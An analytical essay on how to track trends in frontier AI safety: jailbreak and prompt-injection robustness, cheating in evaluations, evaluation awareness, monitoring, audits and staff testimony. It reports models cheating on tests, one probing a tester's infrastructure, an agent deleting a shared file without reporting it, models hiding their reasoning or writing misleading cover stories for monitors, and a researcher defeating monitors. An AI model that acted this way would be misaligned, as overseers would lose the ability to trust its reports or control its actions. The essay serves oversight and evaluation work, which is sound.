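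This comparison is weaker evidence of a trend, because it covers only two models and gives one attack time for each. Suppose an expert has the same small chance of success in every minute of work. If two models are equally hard to break, the chance that the second takes at least *r* times as long as the first is 1/(1 + *r*). For a 42-fold gap (7 hours against 10 minutes), that is 1 in 43, or about 2%, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. For a fourfold gap, it would be 1 in 5. But AISI presented this pair as an example of progress, and a pair chosen for that purpose will tend to show a larger gap than one chosen at random.

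AISI doesn't name the models or say whether the same company made both. If different companies made them, part of the gap may reflect a difference between the companies rather than a change over time. Biological misuse is also one of the areas that companies defend most heavily. AISI still jailbroke the second model, as it did every other system it tested. The forbidden information that the jailbreaks drew out was almost as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would have given.

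### Differences between companies and kinds of request

Even among very recent models, AISI found some that could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks and others that took specialists many hours to break. It also found that the same model was usually much easier to break on subjects other than biological misuse, partly because companies build some monitors to detect only one kind of request. Some models answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were particularly hard to protect, since users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix copies it no longer controls.

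AISI points out that progress can look rapid or very slow depending on which systems and subjects one measures. A developer could truthfully report a fortyfold improvement in its biology protections even if its protections against cyberattacks had not improved.

AISI found that capability and robustness are barely related (R² = 0.097) by comparing models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. This correlation shows only that capability isn't the main cause of robustness. AISI's view that safeguards depend mostly on companies' effort is better supported by its work helping companies test and improve those safeguards. A more capable model can even be easier to break if the monitors around it don't keep up.

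### Findings and testing effort

The simplest way to compare two releases is to count the weaknesses that testers find in each, but the count depends on how hard they look. Suppose testers find 12 weaknesses in 100 hours on one release, then 18 in 300 hours on the next. The count has risen, but the rate has fallen from 12 to 6 per 100 hours. If the two models were equally weak and the findings independent, testers would find 12 or more of the 30 weaknesses in the first 100 hours only about 5% of the time. The evidence therefore suggests that the second model is better, although the counts alone would make it look worse.

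The rate can mislead too, because testers tend to find the easiest weaknesses first. One unchanged model might yield 12 findings in the first 100 hours and only six more in the next 200, which also makes 18 in 300. To rule this out, testers would have to log when they made each finding and compare the findings from the first 100 hours on each model.

They would also have to agree on what counts as a finding. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the testing firm Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours attacking the model's cyber safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in one case the model had done something its policy permits, that six cases led to no working exploit, and that in the other four the model's answers weren't enough on their own to complete the attack. The count for this release could be 11,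 four or none depending on the definition, and Anthropic chose the definition when judging its own model.

Public contests produce far larger counts. The security startup Gray Swan pays people to attack models anonymously, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports 157,308 successful breaks for its newest challenge, in November 2026. Participants sent 5.7 million messages, so 2.8% of attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest. Only about a quarter of the 4,508 participants broke anything, so a change in who takes part could also shift the result.

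Three other measures take more account of effort or harm than a count does.

**Time to first success**, which AISI used, is easy to understand and relates directly to an attacker's effort. But each test yields only one number, and a lucky guess can make a strong model look weak. If nobody breaks the model, testers know only that breaking it would have taken longer than the time they had. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in its 74 hours, and a later model that also survives 74 hours could be much stronger or slightly weaker.

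**Success at fixed effort** is how often an attack works when attackers get the same number of attempts against every model. Anthropic reports this for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. With one attempt, attackers succeeded 0.6% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 0.4% against Claude Opus 5 and 0.1% against Fable 5.1. With 15 attempts, the figures were 6.5%, 4.8% and 1.0%. Both sets of figures show improvement, but someone who saw only the single-attempt results might think that even the oldest of the three models was almost immune.

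OpenAI has published a similar comparison for cyber jailbreaks, in which GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. OpenAI credits new training that makes the model itself more resistant, whereas for GPT-5.6 it had concentrated on the filters around the model. A test of refusals alone would largely miss the effect of those filters, which an attacker on the live service would face as well as the model's refusals.

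**Severity-weighted findings** give serious weaknesses more weight than minor ones. Anthropic rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can do with their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily other people could obtain it. The weights are hard to choose, and they can determine whether the total rises or falls. Suppose testers find ten minor weaknesses and two serious ones in the first release, and 18 minor ones in the second. The total falls from 30 to 18 if a serious weakness counts as ten minor ones, but rises from 16 to 18 if it counts as three.

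The same jailbreak is also more severe on a more capable model, so readers can't tell from the total whether the safeguards or the danger changed. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak in its highest category for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1, so a count of the worst cases shows no trend either.

Success at fixed effort is probably the most useful of these measures for following a trend, because it gives many observations per release. Time to first success is a good supplement for the best-defended models, where a limited number of attempts may produce almost no successes.

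### Cheating in cyber tests

Tests across releases can also track how models behave when nobody is attacking them. In July 2026 the UK's AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which examined whether models broke the rules of its cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model has to hack its way to a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment. AISI counts a shortcut as cheating if the rules forbid it or it falls outside the scope of the task, such as attacking a system that isn't the target. AISI doesn't assume that the model meant to deceive anyone.

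An AI monitor read the models' reasoning and actions in each run. AISI refined it several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that staff had found by hand. Since the monitor may still have missed cases, the rates are lower bounds.

All five models tried to cheat without being instructed to. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%.

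These numbers show no trend at OpenAI. If each model had about 475 independent runs, the margin of error on the difference between two models would be about four percentage points, which is larger than any gap between the three OpenAI models. The 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is harder to attribute to chance. AISI found no clear relation between capability and cheating and concluded that training methods have a substantial influence. If so, a sustained fall in a developer's cheating rate would be some evidence that its training had improved.

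However, this kind of rate gives every case the same weight, and one of AISI's cases was much more worrying than a web search for the answer. AISI had accidentally set the model an impossible task. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on a service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's test infrastructure, which triggered a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against a less secure system. If the next model cheated half as often but did this each time, the rate would improve while the behaviour became more dangerous.

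Rates from different audits are hardly comparable. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) lists two earlier audits of cyber tests. The US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one benchmark, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs. The models, the auditing and the denominators all differ, so the more than hundredfold difference between the lowest and highest rates doesn't show that cheating increased. Changing only the denominator, from successful runs to all runs, lowers Kouremetis's rate from 37.1% to 15.4%, since the models passed 41.5% of all runs and passed 26.1% without cheating.

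The wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat. When Kouremetis listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure, the propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more. Instructions can also change the trend between releases. The technology site All Things How reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and its successor, Opus 4.7, both tried to cheat 45% of the time by default. When told not to cheat, Opus 4.6 still tried 37.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.7. A developer that reported only one of these comparisons would give a misleading account of how much its models had improved.

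### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, could become a more consistent series. The company writes its own benchmarks, keeps the questions private so they stay out of training data, runs each new release on them and publishes every result. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests 20 models for cheating on ordinary tasks, not hacking. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

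So far the tracker is better for comparing models than for following a company. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and its Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, although Gray Swan dates the two reports six days apart. Google's safety practice can't have improved that much in six days, so any trend for Google will depend on which of its models a reader compares. The fairest comparison is between successive models in the same product line. Even then, a small change between releases may come from a single scenario, because the score is an average over 25 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%.

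### A measure repeated in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic reported one measure in much the same form in several system cards during 2026. The company gives a model single requests that are harmful or clearly break the company's usage policy, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, and records the share of answers that don't help with the harm. The September card for Fable 5.1 also contains results for four earlier models. The table below subtracts each result from 100% to show how often the model gave a harmful answer. Other companies use the API to build products on Claude, and Claude.ai is Anthropic's own consumer service.

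| Model | Release in 2026 | Harmful answers, API | Harmful answers, Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 2.91% | not offered |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 3.06% | 0.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | June | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 5.33% | 0.47% |

On the API, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers about 74% more often than Fable 5, but the two models did equally well on Claude.ai. The difference comes from a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that Anthropic adds on Claude.ai and that was absent in the API test. So the underlying model became somewhat less safe, and the system prompt made up for it on Claude.ai.

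Anthropic attributes most of the gap between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 to questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the request and then add practical detail meant to reduce harm. The company grades these answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. The increase exceeds the margins of error, but it doesn't mean the model became 74% more dangerous. The tests also left out the extra filters that Anthropic applies to live traffic.

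Someone who read the summaries instead of the numbers might have missed the change. In June Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 generally performed similarly to its previous models on such tests, and in July it described Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Fable 5.1, describes that model's rate of harmless answers as slightly lower than Opus 5's. Each comparison may be fair, but small declines can add up. If every release gave 10% more harmful answers than the one before, the rate would be 61% higher after five releases (1.1⁵ = 1.61).

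Mowshowitz (2026) raises a similar worry about Anthropic's tests of biological capability in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Scores rise modestly with each model, and he isn't convinced that the method would catch a sudden leap in advance. Comparing each new model with a fixed older model, as well as with its predecessor, would at least show gradual change.

### Changed and saturated tests

The numbers in Anthropic's table are comparable because they all come from one card. The company warns that they differ from those in earlier cards because it routinely updates the test. A reader who compared scores across cards could mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

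Testers often have good reasons for such updates. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic revised its test on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats. For Fable 5.1, it replaced a test on influence operations, such as running networks of fake accounts, with a broader one that counts partial help as harmful. The new test may well be better, but a lower score could just mean that the grading became stricter.

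Dropping easy questions has the same effect. Suppose a test covers two subjects equally, and attacks succeed 5% of the time on one and 60% on the other, for an average of 32.5%. If the testers drop the first subject because companies have nearly solved it, the average rises to 60% even though no model has changed.

Yet a test that stays the same eventually saturates, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish them. Anthropic has retired the cyber benchmark CyberGym from its system cards for this reason. In another test, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training ran a simulated influence campaign. It scored 29.5 out of 32 in one scenario and 28.5 in the other, up from 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. These scores fell within the range for Anthropic's higher danger tier, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the test had saturated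 and partly because the targets were simulated people.

Tests can also saturate at the safe end. On 300 harmful requests about elections, Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gave only harmless answers, while Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67%, or about one failure in 300. This difference isn't evidence of decline, because by the rule of three, a model with no failures in 300 independent requests could still have a true failure rate of up to 1%.

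### Improving attackers and outdated attacks

Attackers improve over time, so AISI's comparison may understate how much harder the second model was to break. If its experts became more skilled in the six months between the tests, the second model would have taken even longer to break with their earlier skills. On the other hand, the 10 minutes for the first model don't include the time other people had spent discovering the public weakness.

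Using the same attacks every time removes this problem but introduces a bias in favour of new models. Gray Swan's benchmark for prompt injection contains 1,804 attacks that people wrote during its contests. According to Anthropic, models that were targets in the contests usually do worse on the benchmark because many of the attacks were tailored to them. A newer model can look safer because nobody has designed an attack for it yet. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that weren't targets, which makes the comparison fairer but removes some older models from the series.

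Anthropic also warns that fixed sets of known attacks can create a false sense of security, and it runs other tests in which an automated attacker adapts to the model. An adaptive attacker better shows what a determined person could do today, but if the attacker improves between releases, the results are no longer comparable. Running both tests would help. If a model resists the old attacks but is as vulnerable to the adaptive attacker as its predecessor was, the developer has probably fixed known weaknesses without making the model harder to attack in general.

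### Scores that rise with general capability

Some tests labelled as safety tests partly measure how much a model knows or how well it reasons. An honesty test, for example, might ask 100 factual questions and subtract wrong answers from right ones, with no penalty for saying "I don't know". Suppose the first model knows 40 answers, guesses wrongly on half of the other 60 and admits ignorance on the rest. It scores 40 − 30 = 10. The next model knows 60 answers and also guesses wrongly on half of the remainder, so it scores 60 − 20 = 40. The score has quadrupled, but the new model is just as likely as the old one to make something up when it doesn't know the answer.

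Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on factual questions without access to sources. The model declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was better than every other Claude model's except Mythos 5's, which was about the same, so comparing the two scores wouldn't reveal the increase in false statements. How often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer would be a better indicator of honesty.

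A standard test of social bias has a similar problem. Mythos 5.1 answered 89.9% of one group of its questions correctly, compared with 84.1% for Mythos 5, yet both models showed almost no measurable bias on questions whose answer was unclear. Higher accuracy on such a test could come from better reading rather than fairer treatment of people.

The simplest check is to compare safety scores with capability scores across many models, as AISI did for resistance to attack. If the two are closely correlated, a better safety score may only mean that the developer trained a more capable model. AISI found a weak correlation, which suggests that its measure largely avoids this problem. Its cheating rates may avoid it too, since they showed no clear relation to capability, but five models are too few to settle it. A score that closely tracks capability would be poor evidence about the developer's safety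 practice, though the test could still be useful, since a more capable model may truly be safer in some ways.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave better in tests than in real use. Suppose a model and its successor both cheat on 20% of real tasks but never cheat when they recognise a test. If the first model recognises a quarter of the tests, testers will measure a cheating rate of 15%. If the successor recognises three quarters of them, testers will measure 5%. The measured rate will have fallen by two thirds with no improvement in real use.

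Developers now treat this as a practical problem. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It advised readers to weigh the results alongside the limits of its monitoring and its findings on evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It also revised a section on cases where the model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Anthropic covers awareness of grading in its system cards for Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

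Researchers usually look for signs of awareness in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. This misses cases in which the model recognises a test but doesn't write that it has. AISI's cheating study shows how much the written reasoning can leave out. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of the actions that AISI classed as cheating, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, as The Decoder reports. Asking the models afterwards didn't solve the problem, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

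The gap may also grow. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks undetected. The company considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If models mention being tested less often from one release to the next, they may be recognising fewer tests or mentioning fewer of the ones they recognise, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which.

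Models can also mistake real systems for test systems. In the 2026 break-ins, Claude models dismissed evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. In both cases, a test result depends partly on what the model believes about its situation, so a developer that makes its tests more realistic may see worse scores even if the model hasn't changed.

Monitoring real work is a useful check because the model has no test to recognise. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or launching other agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The low rate is reassuring, but 0.01% of ten million outputs would still be 1,000 cases, and a monitor can miss some. If test scores improved for several releases while this rate stayed flat, evaluation awareness would be one plausible explanation.

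### Keeping results comparable

The most direct remedy for changing tests is to freeze a set of them, so that the questions, instructions and grading stay the same. The set has to stay private, as Gray Swan's does, or developers may train on it. A frozen set will also saturate, so testers could introduce a harder one before the old one becomes useless and run both for several releases. If a model scores 90% on the old set and 60% on the new one, readers will know that a drop to 60% when the old set is retired comes from the change of test.

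Retesting older models helps to show whether a new model was broken faster because its safeguards are weaker or because the attackers have improved. Suppose testers took 10 hours to break one model last year and 8 hours to break its successor this year. If they can now break the older model in 2 hours with this year's skills and tools, the successor is about four times as hard to break, even though it fell sooner than the older model did last year. The testers would have to ignore jailbreaks they already knew, or the older model would look weaker than it was. They would also need the older model's original safeguards, because a company can change its filters without releasing a new model.

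Anthropic did something similar with an automated test in which one model tries to get another to carry out cyberattacks. It removed two tasks, added seven, upgraded the grader and gave each model eight runs. It then retested Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5 alongside Fable 5.1, and found that Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. This comparison is more reliable than comparing scores from two different cards, although Anthropic designed and ran the test itself.

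Most of the tests in that card were Anthropic's own. Outside testers have less reason to choose favourable tests, but they need access and time, which companies control. Changes in access can also interrupt a series of comparable results. For security reasons, Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking filters on, and these sometimes send requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In Gray Swan's prompt injection tests, the older model handled 23% of the runs for Fable 5.1 and 60% of those for Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, attacks succeeded about as rarely in the runs the older model handled as in the rest, so the new requirement probably made little difference to that model's result. But the testers still measured the whole product rather than the new model alone. A later result would be comparable only if the testers knew which filters were active and how many answers came from another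 model.

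## Records and testimony from inside the companies

Some evidence about a company's safety practice has to come from inside the company, because a test result shows only how a model behaved. This includes evidence of how many days the company allowed for the test and whether anyone changed a decision because of what the testers found.

### Testing time, system cards and staffing

With every release, a company could publish how many days outside testers had to test the model, how long the system card took to appear and how many people worked on safety. Over a few years, readers could learn a good deal from these numbers about whether the company was taking more or less care. But most of the public evidence consists of one-off reports.

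Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside testers often worked on the final version of a model shortly before its release. It doesn't say how many days they had, so its account can't show whether testing time is growing or shrinking. Apollo Research also argues that testing so late could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

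The result therefore depends on whether testing time is measured back from public release or from first use by staff. Suppose a company gives outside testers a new model 30 days before public release, up from 20 the year before, while its own staff start using it 60 days before release, up from 10. The testers have 50% more time before release, but they now start 30 days after staff instead of 10 days before them. OpenAI has disclosed one such case, in which outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use.

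Days are also a poor measure of work because they don't account for the number of testers. Twenty testers with five days have more working time (100 person-days) than four testers with 20 days (80 person-days). The 74 hours that Trajectory Labs spent on Claude Fable 5.1 is a more useful kind of figure, but it covers only one firm's work on one model.

The delay between a release and its system card should be the easiest of these numbers to collect, since both dates are public, but the known cases are scattered. xAI released Grok 4 with no card, and Google's updated Deep Think mode ran for a week before a card appeared, if the Midas Project's inference is right. A series built from such cases would need a rule for missing cards. Suppose a company makes five releases in a year. It publishes three cards on the day of release and one after 20 days, but never publishes the fifth. The average delay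 for the four published cards is five days. If the company makes five releases the next year and publishes only three cards, all on the day of release, the average falls to zero. The share of releases with a same-day card is harder to distort, and it is 60% in both years.

The share of releases that outsiders test has a similar weakness, because it counts a few days with a finished model the same as several months inside the company.

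Companies occasionally admit that they missed a commitment. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it had completed a set of evaluations three days later than its policy required. Such an admission is some evidence that a company checks its own compliance. Fewer admissions over time could mean that the company is keeping more of its commitments or that it has stopped checking.

The number of safety staff means little without the size of the company. If a safety team grows from 50 people to 60 while the company grows from 1,000 to 2,000, the team is 20% larger but its share of the workforce has fallen from 5% to 3%. Departures are also hard to interpret without a normal turnover rate. A team of 100 with normal turnover of 15% loses 15 people a year even if nothing is wrong. News reports cover the departures that come with a public dispute, and a reader can't tell whether the total was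 unusual without turnover figures for earlier years.

California may hold the most regular records of internal practice, because developers covered by SB 53 must send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks of using their models internally. A developer on the default schedule should have sent three or four by early December 2026, so officials may already be able to compare them.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report

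The nearest public equivalent is a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers February 16 to March 16. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) and how hard it would be to shut one down.

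Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought. Each also gave METR non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve.

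METR assessed the companies at a set time, whether or not they were about to release anything, and designed the exercise so that assessors could repeat it periodically. Assessments on a regular schedule are better for studying trends than tests tied to releases. If tests happened only at release, a company that used its best model only internally for a year would go unexamined for that year, even though its staff might be using the model every day. Such tests also produce many observations of companies that release often and few of the others.

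METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them highly robust. The agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to succeed or appear to succeed. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power.

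METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings on monitoring, which are more informative about company practice than the findings on the models. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and an attacker could disable or fool them. A METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving model, and defeated the existing monitors with modest effort. The researcher's private notes would have given the plan away almost immediately if the monitors had covered them. METR thought the models of the time would find the same attack very hard, because they needed to write out their reasoning on hard tasks.

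A single round provides only a baseline. METR tentatively planned another for late 2026 and now lists Amazon among its partners in such pilots. A second round could show whether the monitors still have the same weaknesses, whether monitoring covers more of the agents' work, and whether it has kept up with the models.

METR's headline conclusion would be a poor guide to whether companies' safety practice is improving. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months simply because models were improving, so a second report could be more worrying even if every company had improved its monitoring over the year. METR could measure the change in monitoring separately by repeating the same human attack. If a researcher of similar skill needed three days to defeat the monitors in the first round and three weeks in the second, the monitors would have improved, regardless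 of how the models had changed.

The terms of the pilot limit what a series of these reports could show. Any company could have left without public notice before it approved the disclosure of its information. A second round would partly fix this, because readers would notice if one of the four original companies were missing. But if the company with the weakest monitoring left, the average would rise even if no other company had improved. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It explains that it depends on good working relationships with them and sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Readers of two such reports could probably track the industry as a whole, but not a single company. METR could track each company from its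 private reports.

### A proposal for regular audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes audits more demanding than METR's pilot. Auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and judge its systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety.

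Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered this the highest level reached in practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risk across the company more fully. Auditors take less for granted at level 3 and less still at level 4, where they can rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet has the technical means or the organisation to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

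Auditors would need more access at each level. Depending on the audit's purpose, they might see the insides of models, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power and minutes of its decisions, and interview staff. A few members of the team could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

In its pilot, METR thought it could trust the models' written reasoning partly because the companies said they hadn't intentionally trained it to look legible. An auditor with access to training records could check that statement.

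Brundage and colleagues propose assessing slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture at intervals, reviewing a company again after a major release or serious incident, and monitoring fast-changing systems automatically. Each finding would state its assumptions and expire when they no longer held. Such an audit could produce the missing time series on work done. For example, the auditor could use the company's own records each year to calculate what share of required tests staff had finished before internal use of a model began.

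Raising the assurance level would interrupt such a series. Suppose a company has ten serious faults and a level 1 audit finds three of them. A year later it has eight, and a level 2 audit finds six. The number of findings has doubled although the number of faults has fallen by a fifth. As with a change of test, auditors could run the old checks alongside the new ones. The proposal also lets auditors change their methods as problems emerge, which helps them find problems but makes one year harder to compare with the next.

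A change of auditor can have the same effect, and a company has a motive to change auditors after a bad year. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between a developer and an audit firm.

### Assessments under way in late 2026

By December 2026 several outside teams had begun work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table gives the terms of three of these arrangements, drawn from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives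 Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor and company | Staff and time | Subject or access | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | Anthropic can require redaction of certain sensitive findings |
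| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them | OpenAI sets the scope of access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI's own alignment tests, and a handful of models | No published results on internal-only models; OpenAI can request redactions |

None of these is yet the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, and the two OpenAI pilots in the table were still running or just starting in early December. METR has done the most repeat work on a single company, reviewing several of Anthropic's risk reports within a year, including two reviews of the sections on automated AI research.

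OpenAI's pilots also show that a company can narrow a promise before anyone measures whether it was kept. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would have employee-like access. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx found that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

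Staff testimony matters for measuring trends because staff know which procedures have slipped. An assessor who sees only documents the company has chosen may find the same complete set of forms every year. Employees could explain that they now fill in those forms after the decision has been made.

Transluce plans to publish which access requests OpenAI granted and which it refused, and the two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. The share of requests granted could become a small indicator of trends in openness, but it would be easy to misread because assessors who expect a refusal may stop asking.

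Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that someone could exploit. But to follow a trend, readers would need to know when assessors found each problem and when the company fixed it. Without both dates, a company that fixes problems only when assessors arrive would look much like one that finds its own.

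### What staff say, and who speaks

Employees can describe things that no document records, such as whether managers listen to objections. Some do so through formal channels. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and it protects them from retaliation. From 2027, the state's attorney general must publish yearly anonymised summaries of the employee reports the office reviewed. These summaries will allow some comparison between years, but an increase in reports could come from more problems or from greater trust in the channel.

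In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and caring more about beating their competitors than about safety. *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, which adds some weight because they still had jobs there to lose. But Coxon's accusation is a judgement about priorities and doesn't identify a test that the companies have stopped running.

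The Axios report of November 24, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), drew on more people, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. This is one of the few claims in the article about a change in the companies themselves.

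OpenAI told Axios it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. To test either statement, an outsider would need to know what the requirements were and how often a model had failed to meet them.

One claim in the article is specific enough for assessors to check. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. In early 2026, METR had judged that monitoring the models' reasoning was likely to work. If both accounts are right, a safeguard that all four companies relied on became less dependable within about eight months, even if everyone monitored as carefully as before. METR measured this with known models and methods, whereas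 the later account comes from anonymous sources who may have had a few striking examples in mind. Repeating METR's exercise could settle whether the safeguard has weakened.

The number of employees who speak out is a poor measure of how many are worried. Suppose 100 employees have serious doubts and one in ten is willing to talk to a reporter, so ten do. A year later 200 have doubts, but after some dismissals only one in 50 will talk, so four do. Testimony has fallen by more than half while the number of worried employees has doubled. Testimony can also increase without any change inside the company, because more reporters are calling.

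OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, saying they had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on October 8 and wrote that communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders don't have the evidence to decide who is right about the alleged breach. Staff may become more cautious either way. If they do, a year in which few OpenAI staff raise concerns publicly would be weak evidence that those concerns had eased.

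The direction of other biases is harder to determine. Journalists rarely want contented employees' stories, so testimony is gloomier than average opinion. But people who think a company is reckless may never join it, and employees who own shares may lose money by criticising it. Most employees also see only their own part of the work. Testimony is therefore most useful for helping assessors decide where to look. One documented example of a skipped review is much better evidence of whether a company's practice is improving or decaying than a change in the mood of published interviews.

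### Costly actions and the November delay

An action can be better evidence than a statement if it puts the company at a disadvantage, because a company that cared little about safety would be less likely to take it. One example is the six-week delay to its next model that Anthropic announced on November 30. The delay moves the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, from November to January.

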